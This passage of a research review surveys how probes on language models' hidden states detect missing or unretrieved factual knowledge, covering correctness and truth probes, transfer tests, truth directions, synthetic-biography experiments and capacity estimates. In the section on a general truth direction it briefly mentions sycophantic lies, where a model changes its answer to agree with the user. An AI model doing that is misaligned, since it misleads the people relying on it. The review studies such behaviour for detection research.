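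To test whether these errors could be detected, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state of the person's name, on the attention paid to the name, and on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They also tried two simple predictors, the probability of the answer and the person's page views. The probe at the end of the prompt did best in Llama, with an AUROC of 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones. Page views alone reached 0.87 and 0.48, so most of the unassociated errors were detectable without looking inside the model.

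The hidden states suggest why the probes did so well on unassociated errors. When the model recognises a person, it moves information about that person to the end of the prompt, which makes the hidden states there different for each person. By layer 25, the hidden states behind correct answers and associated errors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. For unassociated errors, the similarity was about 0.5. Little information about the person had reached the end of the prompt, so these states still resembled one another, and a probe could learn their shared pattern.

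### Detecting ignorance with no answer to recover

These correctness probes did best where knowledge is most likely to be missing, since they don't need to find a right answer. They read hidden states that the model computed before answering and give each question a single score. The score for Brenda Johnston would be the same whether the model went on to write "Portland" or her real birthplace.

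A truth probe would have to score those two cities differently. If the model has no information about Johnston's birthplace, the probe can at best favour cities that suit her name. The same missing fact can therefore make a correctness probe succeed and a truth probe fail. For the least popular people, a classifier that always predicted "wrong" would be right on 95% of questions without identifying any birthplaces.

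Correctness probes did badly mainly on errors about better-known people. The model had plenty of information about these people but may still have lacked the right answer. For example, it might have learned a lot about a footballer but not his mother's name, and give his wife's name because that name is strongly associated with his.

Cheang and colleagues also found that unassociated errors, which were easier to detect, were easier to prevent. They trained Llama-3-8B to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors while keeping 1,000 correct answers unchanged. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that had led to associated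 errors.

### Problems with the threshold

The boundary between the two kinds of error is largely arbitrary. The threshold is the mean score of correct answers, so some correct answers fall below it, and half do if the scores are spread evenly around the mean. Those answers would count as "unassociated" by the same rule, although the model presumably used the person's name to produce most of them. Some of the 7,381 unassociated errors must depend on the name too. A lower threshold, such as the level that 90% of correct answers exceed, would move some of them to the associated group.

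Pooling the four relations may make this worse. The same threshold applies to birth dates and mothers' names, but blocking a name could affect them quite differently. Many birth dates begin with the same few tokens, so the next-token probabilities might barely change even if the model has learned the full date.

The threshold also affects the detection results. It classes an error as unassociated if it depends less on the name than the average correct answer does, and as associated if it depends on the name more. Unassociated errors were therefore always likely to be easier to tell from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their attention results unsurprising, and cite two other interventions, on the hidden states of the name and of the last token, as independent support. The first of these is not fully independent, because the name can affect the answer only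 through attention. Better support comes from the link with page views, which the definition does not use, and from a sampling test. In that test, the consistency of five sampled answers per prompt separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with only 0.62 for associated errors.

Even with a perfect threshold, the label "unassociated" would not show that the model lacks the fact. Blocking attention shows whether information about the person influenced the model's answer to that prompt. The model might have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. Cheang and colleagues recorded only one answer per prompt, and repeated sampling by Gekhman and colleagues suggests that a single attempt misses some facts a model can produce.

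### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Work by Ferrando and colleagues on directions for known and unknown entities suggests one way a stored fact could look unassociated. In Gemma 2, the attention components that extract facts about an entity attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" direction in a name's hidden state reduced this attention, even for known entities, while strengthening the "known" direction increased it. Strengthening the "known" direction also made the chat model invent facts about Wilson Brown, the non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

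If the "unknown" direction became active by mistake for a person whose birthplace the model has stored, the model would attend less to the name and might give the wrong city. Blocking attention to the name would then change little, so Cheang and colleagues' method would classify the error as unassociated. The Gemma experiment shows that researchers can induce this mechanism, but neither study measured how often it occurs naturally.

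Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their labels. A model could know other things about an entity labelled unknown, or fail to recall the attributes they tested. They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. This test is less open to the same objection, although they could not rule out overlap with the training text. The "unknown" directions were active more often for these songs, and the "known" directions less often. The main results also held in Llama 3.1 8B, but the effects on refusals were weaker.

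They then searched the small chat model Gemma 2B for a direction that could predict which of the model's attempted answers were wrong. The best direction had an AUROC of 0.732, but it was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It may therefore detect that something is unknown rather than that a particular answer is false.

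Hidden states also differ when a whole question concerns events after training. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, asked Llama 2 7B for details about BBC news stories from 2020, which it had probably seen, and from 2024, which it could not have seen. A small nonlinear classifier that read the hidden state of each question's last token told the two groups apart with 80.2% accuracy. The dates are strong evidence that the model did not know the newer stories. The classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence that the model recognised its ignorance. The researchers matched the headlines for length and general meaning, but the classifier could still have learned which people and events were in the news in each year. Running the same test on a model trained after 2024 would help distinguish these explanations, because the difference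 in hidden states should shrink if it comes from the model's memory.

Ji and colleagues trained similar classifiers to predict whether a response would contain false or unsupported content. The classifiers averaged 84.3% accuracy across 15 types of task. One trained on question answering was 73.3% accurate on new question-answering tasks and 65.1% accurate on translation, while one trained on translation was only 37.5% accurate on question answering. Much of what the classifiers detected was therefore specific to the task, and they don't appear to measure missing knowledge in general.

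### Truth probes by popularity

Few studies, if any, report how well a truth probe separates right answers from wrong ones at different levels of popularity. Cheang and colleagues report results by popularity bin, but their probes predict whether the model is right and cannot rank candidate answers.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports the AUROC of a nonlinear truth probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It also gives each subject a count of n-grams (short sequences of words) as a rough measure of training exposure. Abstract algebra had a count of 5.09 and an AUROC of 0.61, while "global facts" had 12.74 and 0.69. These two results fit the idea that truth probes work better on more familiar material, but algebra also requires reasoning that factual recall does not, so exposure may not be the cause.

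A direct test could compute Gekhman and colleagues' ranking score, K, separately for people with few and many page views, using the same relations and equally plausible wrong names for both groups. If the model had stored nothing about the least-viewed people, K should fall to about 0.5 for them, even if a familiarity probe on the same hidden states stayed accurate.

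## Truth probes on unfamiliar questions and wordings

A truth probe that works well on simple sentences about cities often fails on other material. Its training examples may have been too narrow, or the model's hidden states may not distinguish true from false statements in the new material. An AUROC near 0.5 fits both explanations, but only the second is about what the model has stored or worked out.

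### Transfer and separability

To test transfer, researchers train a probe on one dataset and score it on another. To test separability, they train a new probe on part of the second dataset and score it on the rest. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the hidden states contain the information, and the old probe failed only because its weights were wrong.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one probe on sentences about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Its AUROC was only 0.57 on similar sentences about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city sentences reached 0.82. Someone who ran only the first test might have concluded that the model could not keep count.

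The best-known transfer failure involves negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two early methods: a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell trained on labelled sentences, and an unsupervised method by Burns and colleagues. They found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". The classifier, for example, did not work on negated versions of its training sentences.

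Poulis and colleagues found that, in layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC of about 0 on negated sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". It ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. The probe had probably learned whether the city and country belong together, which makes an ordinary sentence true but a negated one false. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same sentences worked on both kinds.

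A classifier can make a similar mistake without access to a language model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes classifiers that used only short sequences of words. One trained on the ordinary city sentences scored 0.35 on the negated ones, worse than chance, because it had memorised pairs whose labels flip when "not" is added. On most truth datasets, however, classifiers like these scored close to chance, so a probe that does much better must be using something the language model computed.

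*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* applies the separability test to negation by training new probes on negated sentences. These did about as well as probes trained on the original sentences, so the model still represented the truth of the negated sentences and the fault was in the older probes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that a probe can pass validation on familiar data while measuring the wrong thing. It recommends test cases where the properties a probe might be measuring give different answers, such as negated sentences, where "true" and "city matches country" differ.

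### The dispute over a general truth direction

The weights of a linear probe form a vector, which researchers call a truth direction. If a model used the same direction for every kind of statement, a probe trained on one kind would work on all of them.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested correctness probes on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets. The probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On tasks that need other skills, they were no better than scores based on the model's output probabilities, much as probes that read only the question do poorly on mathematics. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

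*Truth is Universal*, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), offers a partial reply by describing two directions, one that tracks truth in all sentences and one whose meaning reverses when a sentence contains "not". A classifier built on this idea was 94% accurate on simple statements. Poulis and colleagues later found that how much each direction explains depends on the layer. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the reversing one.

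The best evidence for a general truth direction comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). They collected true and false statements of five kinds (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) and ran them through Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. These probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. But a single probe trained on all the data did about as well on each kind as the best probe trained on one kind. Poor transfer between two datasets therefore does not prove that they share no truth direction.

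Ying and colleagues also explain why earlier studies found truth directions that seemed unrelated. The usual measure, cosine similarity, treats every dimension of the hidden state equally. They weighted the dimensions by how much the data vary along them:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The hidden states had 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all their variation lay in fewer than 100. Two probes can therefore have very different weights and still give similar outputs, if the weights differ mainly in directions where the data barely vary. The covariance-weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

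The joint probe was trained on every kind of statement in the test, so its success shows only that one rule can fit all of them. That rule may combine several narrower directions, and it might fail on a new kind of statement. Ying and colleagues suggest such a combination to explain a disappointing result with steering, which means adding a direction to the model's computation to change its answers. On a set of short factual questions, steering Llama-3.1-8B along the general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while steering along most of the narrower directions slightly strengthened it.

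Steering had almost no effect on questions where the model had initially preferred the wrong answer. A lack of knowledge would explain this, since steering towards truth cannot supply a name the model doesn't know. But the interventions were too weak to change answers reliably on any questions, so they might also have failed to correct errors where the model knew the fact but didn't recall it.

Poulis and colleagues make the best case against a general truth direction by varying how much computation is needed to check a statement. Probes trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", did much worse on equations with two, and worse still on equations with three. Even a probe trained on three-operation equations had an AUROC of only 0.59 on other three-operation equations when the prompt asked whether an equation was correct. A model that can add and divide is not missing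 a fact here, so it most likely had not computed the result. This is hard to confirm because the researchers did not record whether the models could solve the equations. They also applied linear probes only to the last token, and harder statements were longer.

The two studies are compatible. Ying and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters and mostly statements that can be judged with little calculation, while Poulis and colleagues used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A general direction may well exist for statements whose truth the model has already retrieved or worked out, but it would not help find answers the model has not reached.

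### Answers that are right half the time

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested separability on answers the models had generated themselves. They first reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small nonlinear network that reads the hidden state of a sentence's last token. The probe's training data, True-False, covers six topics, and most of the false sentences contain a randomly chosen value, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the reproduced probe averaged 83% accuracy on topics left out of its training. The best layer of an older model, OPT-6.7B, gave 71%.

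Random values make many of the false sentences absurd, so Servedio and colleagues wrote a harder version. They chose false values that made the sentence about as probable under the model as the true sentence, and often more probable. For example, the false symbol for tantalum (Ta) changed from Cs to Tm. They also dropped facts whose true sentence had a low probability, suggesting the model lacked the knowledge. At layer 16 of Llama 2, accuracy was 77% for probes trained on the new sentences and 74% for probes trained on the old ones, so the probes were evidently doing more than picking the more probable sentence.

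Accuracy dropped more on the models' own answers. The researchers asked each model each TriviaQA question ten times, had GPT-4o mini mark the replies, and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. They trained probes on answers to questions from all but one of the quiz websites in the dataset and tested them on the remaining website. Average accuracy was only about 55% to 60% for both models at every layer tested, and adjusting the cut-off did not help. Probes trained on True-False did similarly badly. Even probes trained on answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored between 48% and 54% on such answers.

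This is a separability failure, since training on the same sort of answers did not fix it, but it concerns partial knowledge. Servedio and colleagues excluded questions that a model nearly always got wrong, because they assumed that a model can judge an answer only if it has some knowledge of the fact. A model that names the right poet in half its attempts has probably stored something about him, although on a question with two obvious options it could be guessing.

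Choosing these questions also removed a clue that inflates other probes' scores. On TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues' correctness probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.83 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But probes that read the end of the question, before the model had begun to answer, reached 0.76 and 0.77. Much of the signal may therefore have reflected whether the model could answer the question at all, which doesn't help a probe tell right answers from wrong ones when each question has about as many of each.

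The same kind of probe does well on ordinary benchmarks. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that it averaged an AUROC of 0.878 across twelve models on HaluBench, a test of hallucination detectors, while several other detectors stayed near chance. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that true and hallucinated answers are linearly separable in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The low scores on TriviaQA therefore probably reflect the choice of questions more than the design of the probe.

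Servedio and colleagues may also have probed the wrong token. Orgad and colleagues found that the truth signal was strongest at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut. In Mistral, probing those words instead of the last token raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.71 to 0.85.

Accuracy may hide some information too, because it applies one cut-off to all questions. Servedio and colleagues published these scores for nine of Llama 2's answers, where anything above 0.5 counts as "true":

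| Question | Answer | True? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First poet buried in Poets' Corner | Sir John Suckling | No | 0.373 |
| | Chaucer, first wording | Yes | 0.551 |
| | Chaucer, second wording | Yes | 0.456 |
| Milk used for Roquefort | Sheep's, first wording | Yes | 0.794 |
| | Cow's | No | 0.851 |
| | Sheep's, second wording | Yes | 0.488 |
| South Korea's first Grand Prix | 1999 | No | 0.291 |
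| | 2010 | Yes | 0.305 |
| | 1966 | No | 0.182 |

The probe classifies five of the nine correctly, barely better than chance. Yet Gekhman and colleagues' ranking score, K, which compares answers only within a question, would be 1 for the poet question, 0 for the cheese question and 1 for the Grand Prix question. A single cut-off would not reveal this, because the Grand Prix scores are all lower than the poet scores. Nine examples chosen as illustrations can't be used to estimate the average K, but they are a reason not to treat 55% to 60% accuracy as a measure of how little the model knows.

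The probe's scores for the two sentences about sheep's milk differ by 0.306, far more than the 0.057 between the first of them and the sentence about cow's milk. In this case, the wording affected the score more than the fact did.

### Known facts in unfamiliar wording

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tests the effect of wording on a larger scale, using ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers took true and false statements from True-False, TruthfulQA, MMLU and the science question set OpenBookQA. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, reordered the clauses to sound like Yoda in *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so the results measure how well probes can separate true from false statements within a version, rather than how well a probe trained on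 one version works on another.

They estimated how unfamiliar a sentence was from its perplexity, which is high when the model gives the sentence's tokens low probability. For a sentence of N tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. OLMo's training text is public, so the researchers could check perplexity, their estimate of how familiar the wording is to the model, against the text itself. Versions of True-False with higher perplexity tended to have fewer word sequences that matched the training text, with a correlation of −0.69.

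On the unaltered True-False sentences, linear and nonlinear probes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and the researchers summarised the fall as the slope of a fitted line. These are some of the slopes for the nonlinear probe:

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
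| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |

The paper calls these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor cannot go below −1. The slopes are useful for comparing models and datasets, but a slope of −1.76 cannot be read directly as a loss of AUROC.

The results for Gemma may not show robustness. Its linear probes had slopes of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on several datasets, but a probe that had learned nothing and scored the same on every version would give the same result. The researchers excluded Llama 3.2 1B from their comparison of model sizes for a related reason. Its AUROC on the original sentences was only 0.59, so it had little room to fall.

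Perplexity does not explain every drop, since translation lowered the AUROC sharply without measurably raising perplexity. Familiarity with a topic did not make the probes more robust either, at least when the researchers used perplexity to estimate how well the training text covered each topic. The AUROC fell quickly on US history questions, which started with low perplexity, and more slowly on electrical engineering questions, which started with higher perplexity. Long sentences may be part of the reason, because some of the topics with the longest sentences were among the least robust.

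### Missing knowledge or a failure of retrieval

If the probe can judge a fact in ordinary wording but fails on an altered version, missing knowledge does not explain the failure, because the model's parameters are the same in both cases. The model probably retrieves less of what it stores when the wording is unusual.

Results on questions the model can answer support this reading. The researchers repeated the MMLU test using only questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their original form. The AUROC was higher throughout but fell at least as steeply, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for the full set in the same analysis. The model had evidently stored much of this material, although some of its correct answers to these multiple-choice questions will have been guesses.

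The model's output, measured by P(True), also became less accurate on the altered True-False sentences. The output and the probe can therefore both fail on a fact the model has stored, and a researcher who tried only the unusual wording could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the fact. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question, so the model may have stored the answers to some of the questions on which both their probe and the model's answers failed. Their questions were short and plainly worded, though, so the effect is likely to be smaller than with typos or reversed clauses.

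Some of the measured drop may come from the method. A typo that changes "Ta" to "Tm" makes a true sentence about tantalum false, but its label stays "true", and machine translation can introduce similar errors. The researchers also chose the best layer for each probe using the original sentences and kept it for the altered ones, though the information might have been easier to read at another layer. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) suggests that the layer matters, because parts of a network can weaken a truth direction built by earlier parts. Removing the component that ran along the direction made truth readable again in 17 of 18 tests.

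The model may never have known these facts. True sentences in ordinary wording may resemble its training text while false ones do not, in which case the probe only detects familiar strings. Servedio and colleagues' harder sentences are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since their probe still reached 77% when the false sentences were often the more probable ones. Even so, a fact that a model can recognise only in certain phrasings is of limited use, and its answers to other phrasings may be no better than if it had never stored the fact.

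Success on one wording of a question can therefore show that the model has the knowledge, but failure on every wording cannot show that it lacks it. Neither Servedio and colleagues nor *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* included a comparison group of facts that the models had certainly never seen, such as the birthplaces of invented people. Without one, it is hard to tell how a probe's score on a half-known or oddly worded fact differs from its score on a fact the model does not know at all.

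## Models trained on facts the experimenter controls

Researchers need to know which facts a model has seen to tell whether it has partly learned a fact or lacks it entirely. This is hard to check in ordinary training text, where the same fact can be worded in many ways. Several groups have therefore invented facts, trained models on them, and controlled how often and in what form each fact appeared.

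### One hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models* (part 3.1), made up 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They chose every attribute except city of work independently and at random, so knowing someone's university doesn't help a model guess her employer. The model can name the employer reliably only if it has stored that fact. They then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, picking each sentence from about 50 templates.

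They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on everyone's biographies. Next they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had read the biographies of the people in the test but had never seen questions about them. Accuracy depended heavily on how much the biographies varied:

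| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 96.6% |

Birth dates, which always came first after the name, account for much of the 9.7%; the model got them right 33% of the time.

The model had learned the text. When it read a biography, it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. A version with 682 million parameters, or nearly 7,000 per person, also failed the test after training on each biography 1,350 times, so model size did not explain the failure.

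### Memorised text that questions cannot reach

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out where in a biography the model's hidden states revealed each attribute. For the people with one fixed biography, they compared the position just before the attribute with the position just before the previous attribute. For those with five shuffled biographies, the table gives the position before any attribute had appeared. The figures are percentages for predicting the attribute's first token:

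| Attribute | Best guess | One biography, one attribute early | One biography, just before | Five biographies, before any attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth city | 2.5 | 5.9 | 100 | 100 |
| University | 37.0 | 37.1 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Major | 4.0 | 5.4 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Employer | 1.5 | 2.4 | 99.5 | 99.9 |

After reading one version of Anya's biography, the model could predict her employer only shortly before the text named it. It had apparently learned that "Meta" follows a particular series of sentences, rather than that Anya works for Meta. After reading five varied versions, it had her employer available as soon as it read her name.

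Another probe was given only the person's name, with a marker before and after it. Its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions across the datasets. People with one fixed biography are a middle case between stored and absent knowledge. The model answers questions about them incorrectly and the name probe also fails, but the model writes the right employer when given the rest of the biography.

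A study such as the one by Gekhman and colleagues would count these facts among its joint failures, even though the model's parameters contain some information about them. That information is of little use to someone asking the model a question, because no fine-tuning method that Allen-Zhu and Li tried made the facts reliably available.

The middle case may be less common in real models. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, accuracy on people with a single shuffled biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though those people's biographies had not changed and the fine-tuning questions were all about celebrities. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, the same addition raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also raised accuracy, to 86.6% on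 the other half, even with one fixed biography per person.

Web text contains many questions and well-documented people, so a large model probably learns to attach most facts to names. However, general text from Wikipedia and books did not help as the celebrities' biographies did, and those biographies helped less when they had a different format. Facts that appear in only one unusual format, such as a row in an old register, are the most likely to be memorised without the model being able to recall them when asked.

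### Measuring capacity in bits

A model can also lack a fact because it has run out of storage capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity in part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*. They counted knowledge in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to specify it. Picking one university out of 300 takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. A whole invented profile, including a choice of pronoun, takes 47.6 bits.

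For N people and a model with P parameters, the number of bits stored per parameter is

R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

Here N₀ is the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible profiles. The losses p₁ and p₂ measure how badly the model predicts the names and the profiles. A model that assigns equal probability to every possible profile has a loss of ln S₀, which makes the second term zero. A model that assigns probability 1 to each person's correct profile has a loss of zero and scores the full 47.6 bits per person.

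The measure also counts partial knowledge. A model that assigns a probability of one third to the right university has log₂(300/3), or 6.6, of the 8.2 bits, although it may well name the wrong university when asked.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. The models could use most of this knowledge to answer questions. Accuracy on questions was noticeably lower than accuracy on the biographies only in models at the limit of their capacity, where the two differed by a factor of 1.2.

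Irrelevant text reduced capacity much more. In one test, seven eighths of the training text described 100 million other people, each mentioned too rarely for the model to learn about them. For useful facts that appeared 100 times, the model then stored as little as a twentieth of the usual number of bits. Training until each useful fact had appeared 1,000 times restored nearly all of the lost capacity. So did marking the useful biographies with a special token and showing each fact 300 times. When the irrelevant text instead repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it did not reduce capacity.

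These ratios give a rough idea of how many people a 7-billion-parameter model could know:

| Training | Bits per parameter | Total bits | People at 47.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 14 billion | 294 million |
| 100 exposures per fact | 1 | 7 billion | 147 million |
| 100 exposures, seven eighths irrelevant text | 0.05 | 0.35 billion | 7 million |

With five independent attributes per person, the top row comes to about 1.5 billion facts. The calculation assumes that the ratios hold for a model 14 times larger than the largest in the main experiments, that the model learns nothing but biographies, and that names take up no room. The true number of people would be lower, since a model also uses parameters for grammar, code and everything else it learns.

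A model's limited capacity can also prove that it lacks some knowledge. Ten million random profiles contain 476 million bits, but a model with 50 million parameters of 8 bits each can store at most 400 million. At least 76 million bits must therefore be missing, regardless of any probe's results. This proof does not identify which facts are missing, and it works only for random facts, because real ones are partly predictable from each other.

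Li cites two other estimates of capacity. Morris and colleagues (2025) put it at about 3.6 bits per parameter, while Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated that memorising all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Allen-Zhu and Li are much more optimistic, and believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a 7-billion-parameter model. If they are right, when a large model lacks a rare Wikipedia fact, the fact probably appeared too few times in its training data, and lack of capacity is not the reason.

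### How models acquire facts and lose them

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked step by step how language models learn similar biographies, mostly using a model with 44 million parameters. They kept some sentence templates for each person out of training and tested the model on those, so it could not succeed by repeating memorised sentences. They also calculated the lowest loss a model could reach if it had learned how common each university or city is but nothing about any individual. A model with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people.

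Learning had three phases. The model quickly learned which answers were common, then its performance stayed at the no-knowledge level for a long time, and finally it began to learn about individuals. The length of the middle phase was nearly proportional to the number of people. In that phase, the model was developing the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the place where the answer begins. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already been through this phase, the delay disappeared.

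A model can therefore be trained on a biography early and retain nothing from it. Making some people appear more often than others shortened the delay, as did starting with a smaller group. In a run with 128,000 people, a model that started with a subset reached 94.9% accuracy. A model trained only on 83,000 people answered correctly for nearly all of them, but its accuracy over all 128,000 would be 63.3%.

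Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people whose biographies it had never read, so it could not have known the facts about them. An ideal model would give the common answers in proportion to their frequency. The trained model did worse because it put too much probability on wrong answers. This overconfidence appeared shortly after the model began to learn about the people in its training text, so the ability to recall facts and the tendency to invent them seem to develop together. The model was still less confident about the unseen people than about the ones it knew, so its output probabilities alone gave some indication that it lacked the facts.

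Training on new facts can also make a model lose old ones. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, long before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns barely changed, so the damage was probably to the facts stored in the MLPs. A small network with no attention behaved in much the same way. Further training on rare people the model had already seen did not cause a similar collapse.

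Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, ran a more realistic test. They resumed the original training of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and added passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. They presented each passage once, ten times in the same words, or ten times in different words. After every training step, they measured the log probability ℓ that the model assigned to the correct ending of each test sentence.

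Each exposure raised this probability, which then fell as training continued on other text. The share of the gain that remained after t steps was

retained(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ(before)) / (ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before))

If ℓ rises from −10 to −8 and then falls to −9, the model has retained half of the gain. Chang and colleagues found that retention fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of t, so a model loses about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and the two ended up at a similar level. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. Models later in training gained no more than models earlier in training.

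From these curves, Chang and colleagues hypothesise a "learnability threshold", a gap between mentions of a fact beyond which the model loses each gain before the next mention and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. This would explain why a model could lack a fact that appears many times in its training text. But they estimated when the gains would reach zero by extending the fitted lines, and did not show a model failing to learn facts spaced that far apart. A fall in average probability also does not prove that the model has lost all the knowledge. In the fine-tuning experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, the model still got some of the original people's attributes right even when its average loss was close to the no-knowledge level.

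### Statements no model could have learned

Experimenters can test existing models on absent facts without retraining them, by inventing the subject of the question. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) did this in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* with 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added statements about things that exist neither in reality nor in fiction, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

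They argue that a probe needs three classes. Let K be what the model has learned and φ a statement. The statement is true for the model if P(φ | K) reaches some threshold, and false if P(not φ | K) reaches a separate threshold. If neither threshold is reached, the model has no basis for judging the statement, and it is classed as "neither". Ordinary truth probes lack this "neither" class. Their training labels also come from the real world, so a statement that Bissau is in Congo is labeled false even if the model has never encountered Bissau.

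Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used conformal prediction to let three kinds of true-or-false probe abstain. This method replaces a single verdict with a set of labels that should include the right one at a chosen rate. They recorded the verdict as "neither" unless the set contained exactly one of "true" and "false". The probes still often labelled the invented statements true or false with confidence. A confident verdict from a truth probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored a fact, unless the researchers have also tested the probe on facts the model cannot know.

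Probes trained on all three classes did much better. The best one, sAwMIL, reads every token in the statement instead of only the last. It also transferred best to the other subjects. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the models encode a third signal, separate from both truth and falsehood.

This signal may reflect the words rather than the model's knowledge. "Staakess" and "Marbate" look made up, so a probe could pick out the sentence by its unusual spelling or by the unfamiliarity that Ferrando and colleagues detected in names. In either case, the probe might miss the gap in knowledge when the city is real but the model has never learned its location. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for missing knowledge.

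The unseen people in the biography experiments would make a better comparison. Their names came from the same lists as everyone else's, so they differ from the people in the training data only in having been left out of it. Zucchet and colleagues measured the model's predictions about these people but did not train truth probes on them.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that future work use events after the training cutoff, which also avoid strange names. As in the BBC news test, however, a probe might detect only the period a text comes from. Some later facts are also predictable, such as the host of an Olympic Games chosen years in advance. A fair test would need outcomes that nobody could have guessed from the training text.

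### From small models to large ones

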